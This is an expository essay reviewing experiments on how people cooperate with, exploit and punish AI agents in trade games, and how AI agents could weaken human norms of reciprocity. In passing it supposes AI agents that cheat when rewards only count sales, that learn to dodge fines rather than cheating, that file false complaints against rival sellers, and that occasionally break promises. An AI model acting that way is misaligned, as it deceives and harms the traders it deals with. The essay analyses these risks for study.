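Training can also respond to losses, but only if they lower the score it is designed to raise. If a developer rewards an agent for every sale it closes, a refund three weeks later will not discourage it from cheating. If the developer rewards final profit instead, the agent may learn to avoid fines without learning to avoid cheating. With a gain of 0.5 and a fine of 1.5, cheating is still profitable on average whenever the chance of a fine is below one third. A selfish person has the same incentive to cheat, but guilt can keep other people honest even when cheating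 is profitable.

### Anger and bystanders

People can get angry at a machine, but it is less clear that they will pay to punish one. According to Fehr and Fischbacher, people judge an action partly by the intention behind it, which they infer from what else the other person could have done. A low offer seems more hostile when a fair one was available. If people think an AI agent was simply following a rule, its actions may seem less hostile. They could blame the owner instead, but the owner may never have asked it to cheat.

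Fehr and Schmidt also describe inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal earnings. A person with this motive might punish a cheat who earned more than she did, whatever the cheat intended. She would have a reason to fine an AI agent if its owner pays the fine and is better off than she is. If nobody keeps the agent's earnings, fining it doesn't make people's earnings more equal.

Some people may punish mainly to get better treatment for themselves. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested this idea against the theory that punishment exists to uphold group norms. Wherever the predictions differed, participants behaved as the self-interested account predicted. People with this motive would have little reason to fine an agent they will never meet again or one that cannot change.

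This kind of self-interest does not easily explain why players in the reshuffled Zurich groups paid to punish, since they had less than a 0.05% chance of meeting the same three people in the next round. Punishment followed much the same pattern in another test in the working paper, where no two players ever met twice.

Of punishment's effects, the effect on bystanders depends least on what the offender is like. A conditional cooperator who sees a marketplace fine an AI seller may conclude that other traders still take honesty seriously, even if the agent learns nothing. This could partly justify punishing agents that don't respond to punishment. But bystanders who see the same agents cheat again after every fine could just as well conclude that punishment is useless.

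The Zurich experiments don't show how strong this effect is, because players never saw the punishments that others received. Contributions rose because people expected to be punished themselves. If people believe that a marketplace applies different rules to human and AI sellers, seeing an AI agent go unpunished may not change what they expect for themselves.

### Do people pay to punish machines?

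Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, told responders whether each offer came from a person or a computer. They rejected unfair offers from people more often than the same offers from the computer, but they still rejected some of the computer's. No other participant stood to receive the computer's share, so these rejections cost nobody else in the game any money, though they may have expressed annoyance at the outcome.

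*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) studied a less obvious kind of unfairness. Sixty students in Germany each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. Some of the programs were extortionate: they rewarded cooperation but kept most of the gain. The harshest one cooperated 69% of the time after a round in which both sides had cooperated, and 54% of the time after it had cheated a cooperator. It never cooperated after the other player had defected. Someone who always cooperated with it would therefore be cheated in about 36% of rounds, but would still earn more than by defecting. For every euro the program earned above the mutual-defection payoff, the human could expect to earn about a third of a euro above it.

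Other programs were generous. They always cooperated after the human had cooperated, and sometimes after the human had defected. In all treatments, a person who wanted to earn as much as possible should have cooperated in every round.

People cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those playing against extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all, compared with one person in thirty playing against generous ones. Against the harshest program, cooperating ten percentage points less often cost the person 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Each cent a person gave up by withholding cooperation thus took about 2.6 cents from the program, close to the ratio in typical punishment experiments.

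Hilbe and colleagues doubt that people cooperated less simply because they hadn't worked out that cooperating would earn them more money. The generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar financial incentives, yet people learned to cooperate with them. More than half of the participants also said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

But the researchers did not tell participants whether their opponent was a person or a computer, so many may have assumed that they were punishing a person. It is unclear from the main text whether anyone received the program's earnings. The experiment therefore shows that people resist extortionate behaviour even when a program produces it, but not that they would pay to punish a partner they knew to be a machine.

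It also shows how punishment could influence an owner without affecting the program. The programs never changed their strategy during the game. The most extortionate one earned 19.2 cents per round on average, while the most generous earned 23.7 cents, about 23% more. An owner comparing those figures would choose the generous program, but an owner who only checked whether a program beat its partners would wrongly choose the extortionate one, which did better than each person it played against.

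Neither experiment covers the case that matters most for trade, in which people know that their partner is an AI agent and that its earnings go to a real owner. They might be more willing to punish than people were in the ultimatum game with a computer, because they know about the owner, but less willing than the German students were, because they know the partner is a machine.

### When the AI agent is the victim

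AI agents can also weaken punishment by replacing people who would have punished cheating. If cheating gains a trader 0.5 and the fine is 1.5, honesty is more profitable when more than a third of the trader's partners punish cheating. If 30% of those partners are AI agents that never punish, the share needed among the human partners rises to about 48%. A purely profit-seeking agent would not pay to punish a cheater it did not expect to meet again, and it has no anger to make it do so anyway.

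An owner could program the agent to punish anyway. Its threat might then be more believable than a person's, because the agent would not calm down or decide the matter wasn't worth the trouble. But each owner would still save money by leaving the punishing to other people's agents, so the owners would again face the second-order free-rider problem.

Agents that punish automatically could also punish unjustly. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that when agents compete for partners, they may punish honest rivals to look better by comparison. A seller could similarly have its agents file false complaints against competitors, with much less effort than a person would need to write each one. The risk to the seller's own reputation could discourage this, provided others can trace the complaints back to the seller.

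## Do people cooperate with AI agents as they do with people?

People often deal honestly with strangers even when nobody could punish them for cheating. If they treated AI agents the same way, cooperation in a market of people and AI agents would depend less on fines and ratings. In most experiments, though, people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, a difference researchers call the machine penalty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) distinguishes responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to return its cooperation. A person can notice that a machine has been generous without feeling she owes it anything.

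### A single deal with a machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which Americans played one short game for money, either with an anonymous person or with an AI agent. In the trust game, the first player could end the game at once, leaving both with 30 points ($0.60), or let the second player decide. The second player could then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The prisoner's dilemma used the same payoffs, so g and l are both 0.75. The researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as humans do. It cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

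They also used the stag hunt and chicken, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game. The table shows how many participants expected their partner to cooperate and how many cooperated themselves.

| Game | Expected cooperation from a person | Expected cooperation from an AI agent | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
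| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI agent as from a person, but they exploited the AI agent more often. The gap was largest among second players in the trust game, who already knew that their partner had trusted them. First players, who had nothing to gain by exploiting their partner, trusted AI agents as readily as people.

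The stag hunt tests whether people simply wanted to beat the machine. In it, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100 but leaves the partner with nothing. Few participants were willing to give up 50 points to come out ahead, and the difference between human and AI partners was not statistically significant.

In the trust game, the first player might trust the second out of self-interest. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed another game in which one player could take a risk to do the partner a favour, with nothing extra to gain. The partner then either split $2 equally or kept it all. When the favour came from a person, 43% split the money, compared with 22% when it came from an AI agent, though only about 50 people in each group reached this stage. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if the favour had come from an AI agent.

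### The same games in Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played these games in the earlier experiments. In Japan, 66% of second players in the trust game repaid a person's trust and 56% repaid an AI agent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% of players there cooperated with a person and 42% with an AI agent.

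The Japanese participants may still have had a machine penalty, although neither difference in Japan was statistically significant. In the most relevant choices from both games combined, they cooperated with people 69% of the time and with AI agents 61% of the time. If the true gap is that size, the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting it. There is stronger evidence that the gap in the trust game is smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap did not differ significantly between the two countries.

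Guilt followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI agent. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent averaged 2.5, and felt about as guilty when they had exploited a person. The ratings cover only people who exploited their partner, so they leave out anyone whom guilt had stopped from doing so.

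Karpus and colleagues speculate that people in Japan may be more inclined to think that robots can have feelings. The participants might also have been thinking of a human who would benefit, although the agent's points went to nobody.

### Why kindness was not enough

An agent's behaviour also affects how people treat it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, only AI agents that acted fairly drew as much cooperation as humans did. Students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each time with a new partner. Before choosing, the partners sent each other two messages. The main results come from students who knew whether they were dealing with people or "intelligent machines". The agents ran on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, and differed only in the character their instructions described. Selfish agents looked after themselves,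 cooperative agents tried to help both players, and fair agents balanced the two with a slight preference for their own interests.

Students cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents than with other students, and about one standard deviation less with the selfish ones.

Students readily agreed to cooperate with the cooperative agents and then often broke the agreement. These agents always kept their promises and wrote clearer and more courteous messages than the fair agents did. Students also rated them as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, so distrust does not explain why the agents did badly.

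Students' beliefs about one another offer a better explanation. After the game, the researchers paid them for correctly estimating how often the other participants had cooperated. Students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, above even those who had played with people. Students who had played with cooperative agents were split, with some expecting others to return the agents' kindness and some expecting them to exploit it. Unconditional kindness seems to have left it unclear which of these was the decent response. Students' own cooperation was more closely related to these estimates than to any of their opinions about the agents.

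The direction of causation is uncertain, however, because students gave their estimates after playing. Those who had exploited the agents may have assumed that everyone else did too.

Across all three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke their promises. The cooperative agents never broke a promise, the fair ones sometimes did, and the selfish ones usually did, so this pattern largely reflects the differences between the three characters and is weak evidence that a few lies make an agent more persuasive. The researchers suggest that fair agents did well because, like most people, they were willing to cooperate but ready to stop if others took advantage.

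Some of the machine penalty remained even with the fair agents. Students broke promises to these agents more often than promises to people, but total cooperation was similar because students reached more agreements with the agents.

### Playing the same partner again

People who interact with a machine repeatedly can learn that it is reliable, but knowing that it is a machine may still make them less willing to cooperate. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a human or a bot and misled others. Bots were better than humans at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants believed they were playing a bot.

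In *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, 2023), 101 people played long trust games against the same simple program. Participants who thought they were playing a person trusted it 43% of the time, while those who knew it was an algorithm trusted it 23% of the time. The gap widened as the game went on. But the points had no cash value, and some of the gap may come from human contact, because participants in the "person" group had met their supposed opponent on a video call. A third group, who knew they were playing an algorithm but had met the experimenter by video, trusted it 30% of the time, and their trust declined more slowly.

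Earlier attempts to make machines seem more human had little success. Hsieh and Cross (2022), for example, found that robots' displays of negative emotion did not affect how much people cooperated with them in a prisoner's dilemma. The fair-agent paper cites this as one of several signs that expressive or human-like faces do little to reduce the machine penalty.

Conversation seems to increase cooperation much more. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. Without chat, they cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one further percentage point.

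A fourth group chatted with another person before every round and cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who chatted with the AI. The gap was no longer statistically significant by the last three games. There was no sign of a machine penalty once people could talk to their partner. Anwar and Georgalos did not test pairs of people without chat, so their experiment can't show whether chat removed a penalty or this game never had one. A 2018 experiment by Crandall and colleagues found that a learning algorithm roughly doubled mutual cooperation when it could send ready-made messages.

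The low cooperation without chat cost people money. GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the first round and mostly played tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, someone who always cooperated would earn 150 points per game on average, while someone who always defected would earn 105, or £3.60 less. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of people without chat always defected. Some people seem to have learned to cooperate, because the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

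People who could chat before every round also seemed to play differently against the AI. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, at 40%. Against the AI, its estimated share was zero, and 40% of people cooperated unconditionally. These estimates are rough because the two strategies look the same as long as nobody defects, and the AI rarely defected first.

### Who gets the machine's money?

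Cheating an AI agent may harm the person or organization it acts for. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed 160 experiments with machine players and found that in 132 of them, the experimenters told participants nothing about where the machine's earnings went. They then tested how much this information matters.

Participants made 30 choices between a split of money that favoured themselves and one that was better for their partner. The partner was either passive or had first made a choice that helped or hurt the participant. The table shows how often participants chose the more generous option.

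| Partner and recipient of the earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| Person, who keeps the money | 30% |
| Machine, earning for another participant | 24% |
| Machine, earning for its programmer | 24% |
| Machine, which keeps the money | 13% |
| Machine, with nobody receiving the money | 9% |
| Machine, with no information about the money | 14% |

Most of the gap disappeared when participants knew a human would benefit. Von Schenk and colleagues estimate from these choices that someone who was better off than a human partner would give up about 53 pence to bring the partner another £1. They would give up about 31 pence if the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a person, and almost nothing if no human benefited. People also returned kindness to a machine only when they knew somebody would receive its earnings.

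Participants who had no information seem to have believed what suited them. After playing, 42% of them said that nobody received the machine's money, compared with only 18% of people who read the same instructions but did not play. A trader who wants to cheat an AI agent may similarly forget that the agent has an owner.

Most experimenters don't tell participants who receives the AI's earnings, so their results may overstate how badly people would treat an agent whose owner they could see. But in four follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues (2021) told half of the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the trust game. People may sympathize less with an institution than with an individual, so they might not treat a large company's agent much better if it named the company.

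### One machine among several people

A machine may matter less when it is one member of a group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports public goods games in which 236 people played in groups of three humans and one program. The researchers described the program as a human to some groups and as an AI to others. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, who saw only the group's total contribution.

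Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40, whatever the label. The estimated difference between labels was 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out an effect as large as 5 tokens in either direction. Mutzner and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that the AI label would reduce contributions, but they had not preregistered this test.

With this design, the AI label was unlikely to affect how people played. Only one player in each group of four was a machine, and nobody could see what it did. Anyone who held back tokens to exploit the AI would also have taken money from the two other people in the group.

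The programmed player's behaviour didn't matter much either. It always contributed everything in some groups and nothing in others, a gap worth 37.5 tokens per round to each member, yet the researchers found no significant difference in what people contributed. If people barely reacted to a free-rider, their indifference to a label is weak evidence of how they would treat an AI agent whose behaviour they could see.

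In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) ran a 20-round public goods game with nearly 2,000 people in groups of four. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. These people contributed an average of 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round. People who were told that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as those who believed their group was entirely human.

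Players in this part of the experiment also saw only the group total, so hiding individual actions is not enough to remove the machine penalty. The presence of other people probably matters more. The penalty persisted when another set of players could see each contribution.

Part of the gap may have come from people reacting to each other's low contributions. In the "machine" groups, each of the four people thought the others were machines and gave less, so everyone saw a smaller total and had another reason to hold back. Real AI agents might not have reacted this way.

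People were also less willing to reward partners they thought were machines. They used 47% of their opportunities to reward supposed machines, compared with 73% for people. The gap in contributions closed only when players could both reward and punish.

### Which explanations fit?

In the one-shot games, people predicted at least as much cooperation from machines as from other people, so an expectation that machines would be cold or selfish probably does not explain why they cooperated less with them. The Chinese students also exploited cooperative agents that they rated as more trustworthy than people. Distrust may still develop in longer relationships, since participants in Liefooghe and colleagues' experiment trusted the supposed algorithm less and less.

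The lack of retaliation can't explain the one-shot results either, because human partners couldn't retaliate in those games. It could matter indirectly if people carry over habits from daily life, where a cheated person may protest and a machine usually doesn't. But GPT-5.2 did retaliate, and about 40% of people who played without chat still always defected against it.

The idea that cheating a machine harms no one fits more of the evidence. It explains why people became more generous when a human received the machine's earnings, and why contributions fell only when people thought no other humans were in the group. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports that people believe software behaves as if it wants money but do not think it actually does.

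This explanation is incomplete. People treated the fair and cooperative agents differently, even though both were software. Participants in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment were also slightly less generous to a person behind a machine than to a person they dealt with directly, although a human received the money in both cases.

Reduced guilt is a closely related explanation, because people are less likely to feel guilty if they think they have hurt nobody. The guilt ratings in both the United States and Japan fit this explanation, but they show only a correlation. The convenient beliefs about where the money went are further indirect evidence, because people who felt no guilt about taking a machine's money would have less need to tell themselves that nobody was losing it.

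A combination of these explanations seems most likely. People find exploitation easier to excuse when they see no victim, and they then look to what others do to decide whether it is acceptable.

### When most partners are machines

The results from Mutzner and colleagues are weak evidence about a market made up mostly of AI agents, because people were the majority in every group. Makovi and colleagues came closer by comparing groups in which one or two of the three partners were supposedly machines with groups in which all three were, but this doesn't show where the penalty would begin in a market of thousands. The comparison is most relevant to shared goods, such as a marketplace's reputation, where one person's restraint benefits everyone.

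Most trade is between two parties, so the two-player experiments are more useful here. Suppose people keep treating each kind of partner as Americans did in the trust game. They would repay trust 75% of the time if all their partners were human, but 42% of the time if four in five were AI agents, even though nobody had become less honest towards people. At the Japanese rates, the fall would be only from 66% to 58%.

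AI agents might then adapt. In that trust game, a first player who stops at once keeps 30 points, and one whose trust is repaid gets 70, so trusting earns more on average only if more than 43% of second players repay the trust. A human who trusted Americans would earn about 53 points on average, but an AI agent would earn about 24, so a profit-seeking agent would learn to stop trusting them. In Japan it would earn about 39 points and go on trusting. Karpus and colleagues (2021) warn that machines that learn from such treatment may become less cooperative. People would then have good reason to expect machines not to cooperate, even if they had not expected it at first.

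These figures come from single deals without conversation, reputation or a known owner, so they probably understate how much people would cooperate with AI agents in much real trade. People who could chat with GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 84% of rounds, though all their partners were machines. Students with no human partners also cooperated at normal levels with the fair agents. But both experiments were short, and people brought their norms from a world where most of their partners were human.

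People who cooperate a lot can also be easy to exploit, like the humans in Pires and Santos's model who came to help everyone. Anwar and Georgalos's estimates suggest that many people cooperate unconditionally with an AI agent. Participants who had threatened to punish an AI or human partner for defecting carried out the threat only about half the time.

The easiest improvement may be to tell buyers whom an agent represents. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people made generous choices 24% of the time when they knew that a machine was earning for a person, compared with 14% when they didn't know where the money went and 13% when the machine kept it. A small seller could benefit from having the agent give the seller's name, but an agent trading on its own account would have no person to name.

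## Do people trust each other less when AI agents are common?

People could exploit AI agents and still deal honestly with each other if they treated the two separately, but they might not. Someone who has met many selfish AI agents may start to expect people to be selfish too. She may also be unable to tell whether a person or a program is making the other side's decisions. Or she may lose the habit of returning favours once software handles the deals in which she used to return them. Researchers have tested something close to each of these effects, but only within single sessions.

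### Why contributions fall among willing people

Most people cooperate only if they think others will, so a partner who never cooperates can change how the rest treat each other. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this tendency in 44 students in Zurich. In groups of four, with 20 tokens each, the students played one round of the public goods game that Fehr and Gächter had used to study punishment, but without the punishment. Each student chose a contribution and also filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A four-sided die then picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three gave the amount they had chosen outright. Everyone therefore had a reason to fill in the table honestly, and a purely selfish student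 would write 0 in all 21 rows.

In a public goods experiment with 44 students, 13 (30%) gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Most of them gave somewhat less than the others did, and only four students matched the others exactly. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and found largely the same pattern. People who give generously whatever others do are very rare.

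Suppose three people share a group with an AI agent that never contributes. Each person contributes 10 tokens in the first round, and after that matches the average contribution of the other three members in the previous round. In round 2, each person gives 6.7 tokens, the average of 10, 10 and 0. Their contributions then fall by a third every round, reaching about 0.3 tokens by round 10. None of them is trying to exploit the others, but they see only the group's average, so they can't hold back from the agent without also holding back from each other.

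Contributions can fall even without a free-rider when people match each other imperfectly. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students fill in the same kind of table and also play ten rounds in groups that changed every round. They classified 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free-riders. Averaged over all the students, the answers come to about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others give. Leaving out the free-riders raises this to roughly 1.24 plus 0.55 per token. The table shows what each willing member gives if everyone expects the others to repeat their last contribution.

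| Round | Exact matchers only | Three exact matchers, one free-rider | Typical willing students only | Three typical willing students, one free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Eventually | 10 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Fischbacher and Gächter reached the same conclusion by simulating their own sessions. Contributions declined mainly because people gave a little less than they expected others to give, and free-riders only sped this up. Keeping selfish AI agents out of a group would therefore slow the decline without stopping it. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, however, expects groups to maintain high contributions when their members know that the others are cooperators too.

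Some researchers doubt that disappointment causes the decline. Players in these games usually see both what others gave and what they earned, so they may be learning that keeping their tokens pays. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information and favoured learning as the explanation. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025) studied players' motives in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* The management summary of their research attributes at least 40% of measured conditional cooperation to confusion and similar factors, and very little to reciprocity.

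If they are right, the calculation exaggerates how far one free-rider can drag a group down. The experiment by Mutzner and colleagues also supports this, since people barely reacted to a programmed player that gave nothing. But Fischbacher and Gächter cite an experiment by Andreoni in which contributions recovered when the game restarted. People who had only learned that free-riding pays would have had no reason to start contributing again.

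### Expecting less of other people

Expectations can change quickly. Fischbacher and Gächter paid their students to predict in every round what the others would give. A new prediction was close to a weighted average of the student's previous prediction (about 57%) and what the others had just given (42%).

Suppose a player expects 10 tokens from others and then spends three rounds with AI agents that give nothing. By this rule, her expectation drops to about 2. If she then joins a group of people who each give 10, it recovers to about 8.5 after three more rounds. But if all four members of the new group have had the same experience, and each gives what they expect the others to give, they start at about 2 tokens and stay there, because nobody sees anyone give more. Low expectations would last longest where nearly everyone had dealt with such agents.

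This assumes that people apply what they learn about software to other people, which the students' predictions can't show. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), an experiment at the University of Bonn, comes closer to testing this. It studied people who could not use AI themselves but knew that others in their group might consult it, though people still made every decision.

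In April 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 241 participants to three conditions. In the first, nobody could use AI and everybody knew it. In the second, participants could not use AI, but the researchers told them that some group members could. In the third, participants could use AI and knew that some of the others might be deciding without it.

Everyone played two games once each, in groups of four. One was the public goods game with the Zurich payoffs. In the other, a weakest-link game, each member divides 20 hours between private work and a joint project. An hour of private work earns one coin. The project pays every member 1.6 coins for each hour contributed by the member who contributes least. If all four contribute 20 hours, each earns 32 coins, but if one contributes nothing, the three who contributed 20 earn nothing. Players gain nothing by free-riding on the others' effort,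 so even a selfish player should contribute as many hours as the least active of the other three. A player who guesses that number too high earns nothing for the extra hours.

Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that possible AI use would lower contributions, because people would expect AI to recommend selfish choices. They predicted more effort in the weakest-link game, because AI advice could show that everyone gains from working hard. The table compares the two groups who couldn't use AI themselves.

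| Average, out of 20 | Public goods, nobody may use AI | Public goods, others may use AI | Weakest link, nobody may use AI | Weakest link, others may use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own contribution or effort | 9.5 | 7.4 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Expected of others | 7.8 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Considered appropriate | 7.3 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| Thought others considered appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.0 |

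Contributions in the public goods game were 22% lower when others might use AI, and effort in the weakest-link game was 18% lower, contrary to the prediction. The evidence on contributions is fairly weak, because the difference would not have met the usual standard of statistical significance if the researchers had tested for a change in either direction rather than only for a fall. The public goods game also always came first, so people who held back in it may have carried that mood into the weakest-link game.

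Lower expectations seem to explain the drop in effort. Once Atella-Suri and Kube adjusted for what people believed about the others and about the right thing to do, the gap in effort shrank from 2.2 hours to 0.4 and was no longer significant. In the public goods game, the same adjustment left a gap of about 2.5 tokens. People there expected almost as much from others as before. Their estimate of how much others thought people should contribute clearly fell, by two tokens, but this didn't account for their own lower contributions.

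Social distance is another possible explanation. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated their closeness to the group at 6.2 on average when nobody could use AI, and their closeness to members who might use AI at 5.0. A gap of more than 2 tokens remained after also adjusting for closeness. Participants gave these ratings after making their choices, so some may have been justifying those choices.

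Participants who could use AI gave an average of 7.1 tokens, just as little as those who were banned from using it, so resentment of the unequal ban probably doesn't explain the low contributions. Some of the participants who could use AI may have been following its advice, though. When Atella-Suri and Kube put the public goods game to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant 100 times, it recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times. With advice this varied, participants had good reason to be unsure what AI-advised partners would do.

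The participants' basic attitudes hardly changed. The researchers classified 73% as conditional cooperators when nobody could use AI and 80% when others might, and the share of free-riders was about the same. But the conditional cooperators responded less strongly when others might use AI, giving 0.80 more tokens for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.94 when nobody could. This kind of imperfect matching makes contributions decline when a game repeats.

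This game did not repeat, and participants chose without learning what their partners had done. The effect could fade once people saw AI users contribute normally, or grow if AI users didn't. The earlier studies that Atella-Suri and Kube review had mixed results. Shen and colleagues (2025) gave one of two players a chatbot adviser and found no significant change in cooperation, although players without one saw their assisted partners as more competitive and less warm. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) found that adding an automated co-worker to a team lowered trust and effort, even where the automated co-worker outperformed the humans.

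### Not knowing who is human

Buyers often can't tell whether a seller or an AI agent is answering their messages. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, compared how people act when they know whether an AI is making the other side's decisions and when they don't. In their main experiment, 2,905 people in the United Kingdom made choices in five games. One player in each pair was supported by an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. In some conditions, ChatGPT took over that player's decisions at random, and in others the player could choose to delegate to it. The player received the money in both cases, so cheating ChatGPT still took money from a person.

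When the use of AI was disclosed, the other player made one choice for a partner who decided personally and another for a partner whose decision came from ChatGPT.

| Choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Returns to a partner who trusted (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
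| Offers in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but most are modest. Asking people for both choices side by side may have widened the gaps by suggesting that the choices should differ. People treated ChatGPT no better when it decided as someone with their partner's preferences would, based on the partner's answers to seven questions about their own character.

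Other participants could delegate in secret, so their partners made a single choice without knowing whether the person or ChatGPT would decide. Players handed over 41% of decisions in this condition, compared with 38% when delegation was open, and they expected others to delegate too. Yet people treated these uncertain partners no worse than known humans. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the choices into an index of how far those choices served the players' earnings. It was 0.69 towards known humans, 0.65 towards ChatGPT and 0.71 towards partners who might be either. The index for uncertain partners would have been about 0.67 if people had weighed the odds of facing a human or ChatGPT, so they seem to have given these partners the benefit of the doubt.

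This appears to conflict with the Bonn result, where the mere possibility of AI use lowered contributions. Dvorak and colleagues had 976 people in this comparison, while the Bonn study had 161. Their participants could also delegate some of their own decisions, whereas those in Bonn faced a ban on AI use that might not apply to others. Opinions of AI may also have changed in the years between the two experiments. For now, the evidence that uncertainty alone makes people less cooperative is weak.

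Unlike a market, neither experiment let people learn from bad deals. In the bicycle example, a buyer who pays first gains $50 from an honest seller and loses $100 to a cheat. Suppose 10% of human sellers cheat and 60% of AI sellers do. A buyer who can tell them apart buys only from people and earns an average of $35 per deal. If she can't, and half the sellers are AI agents, 35% of all sellers cheat and she loses an average of $2.50. She would then stop paying first, and honest human sellers would lose her business even though their behavior hadn't changed.

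Disclosure would protect those sellers, but it made people less cooperative in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. Which effect matters more depends on how the agents behave. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so people who cooperated less with it in those games were wrong to distrust it. In the trust game it often returned little, so some distrust was justified. People could rarely have recognised ChatGPT from its decisions alone. When 647 other participants saw pairs of decisions and had to pick out ChatGPT's, they did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time.

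### Getting out of practice

Software can also remove occasions for people to do each other favours. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) studied this with 300 people who drove small robot cars over the internet. Two players drove towards each other on a single-lane road, ten times in a row. Each could earn up to $1.50 a round, and less the later they arrived. Leaving the road to let the other pass cut a car's speed by 75%, but if neither gave way, they crashed. This is the game of chicken, and players who meet repeatedly can share the lost earnings by taking turns to give way.

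Some cars braked once, automatically, when they came close to an obstacle. Others steered off the road by themselves at the last moment, and some did both. Half of the pairs could also send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which players were taking turns, with 15 pairs in each cell.

| Car | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
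| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave players more time to decide, while automatic steering made the decision for them. Players with automatic steering drove faster, sent fewer messages and acted purely in their own interest 79% of the time, compared with 14% in manual cars.

Much of this was a sensible response to a different game. Once the cars couldn't collide head-on, driving straight ahead was the best choice whatever the other player did. Players with automatic steering and messages earned more, 65 cents a round instead of 56. They didn't need reciprocity, so its absence doesn't show that they had lost the norm.

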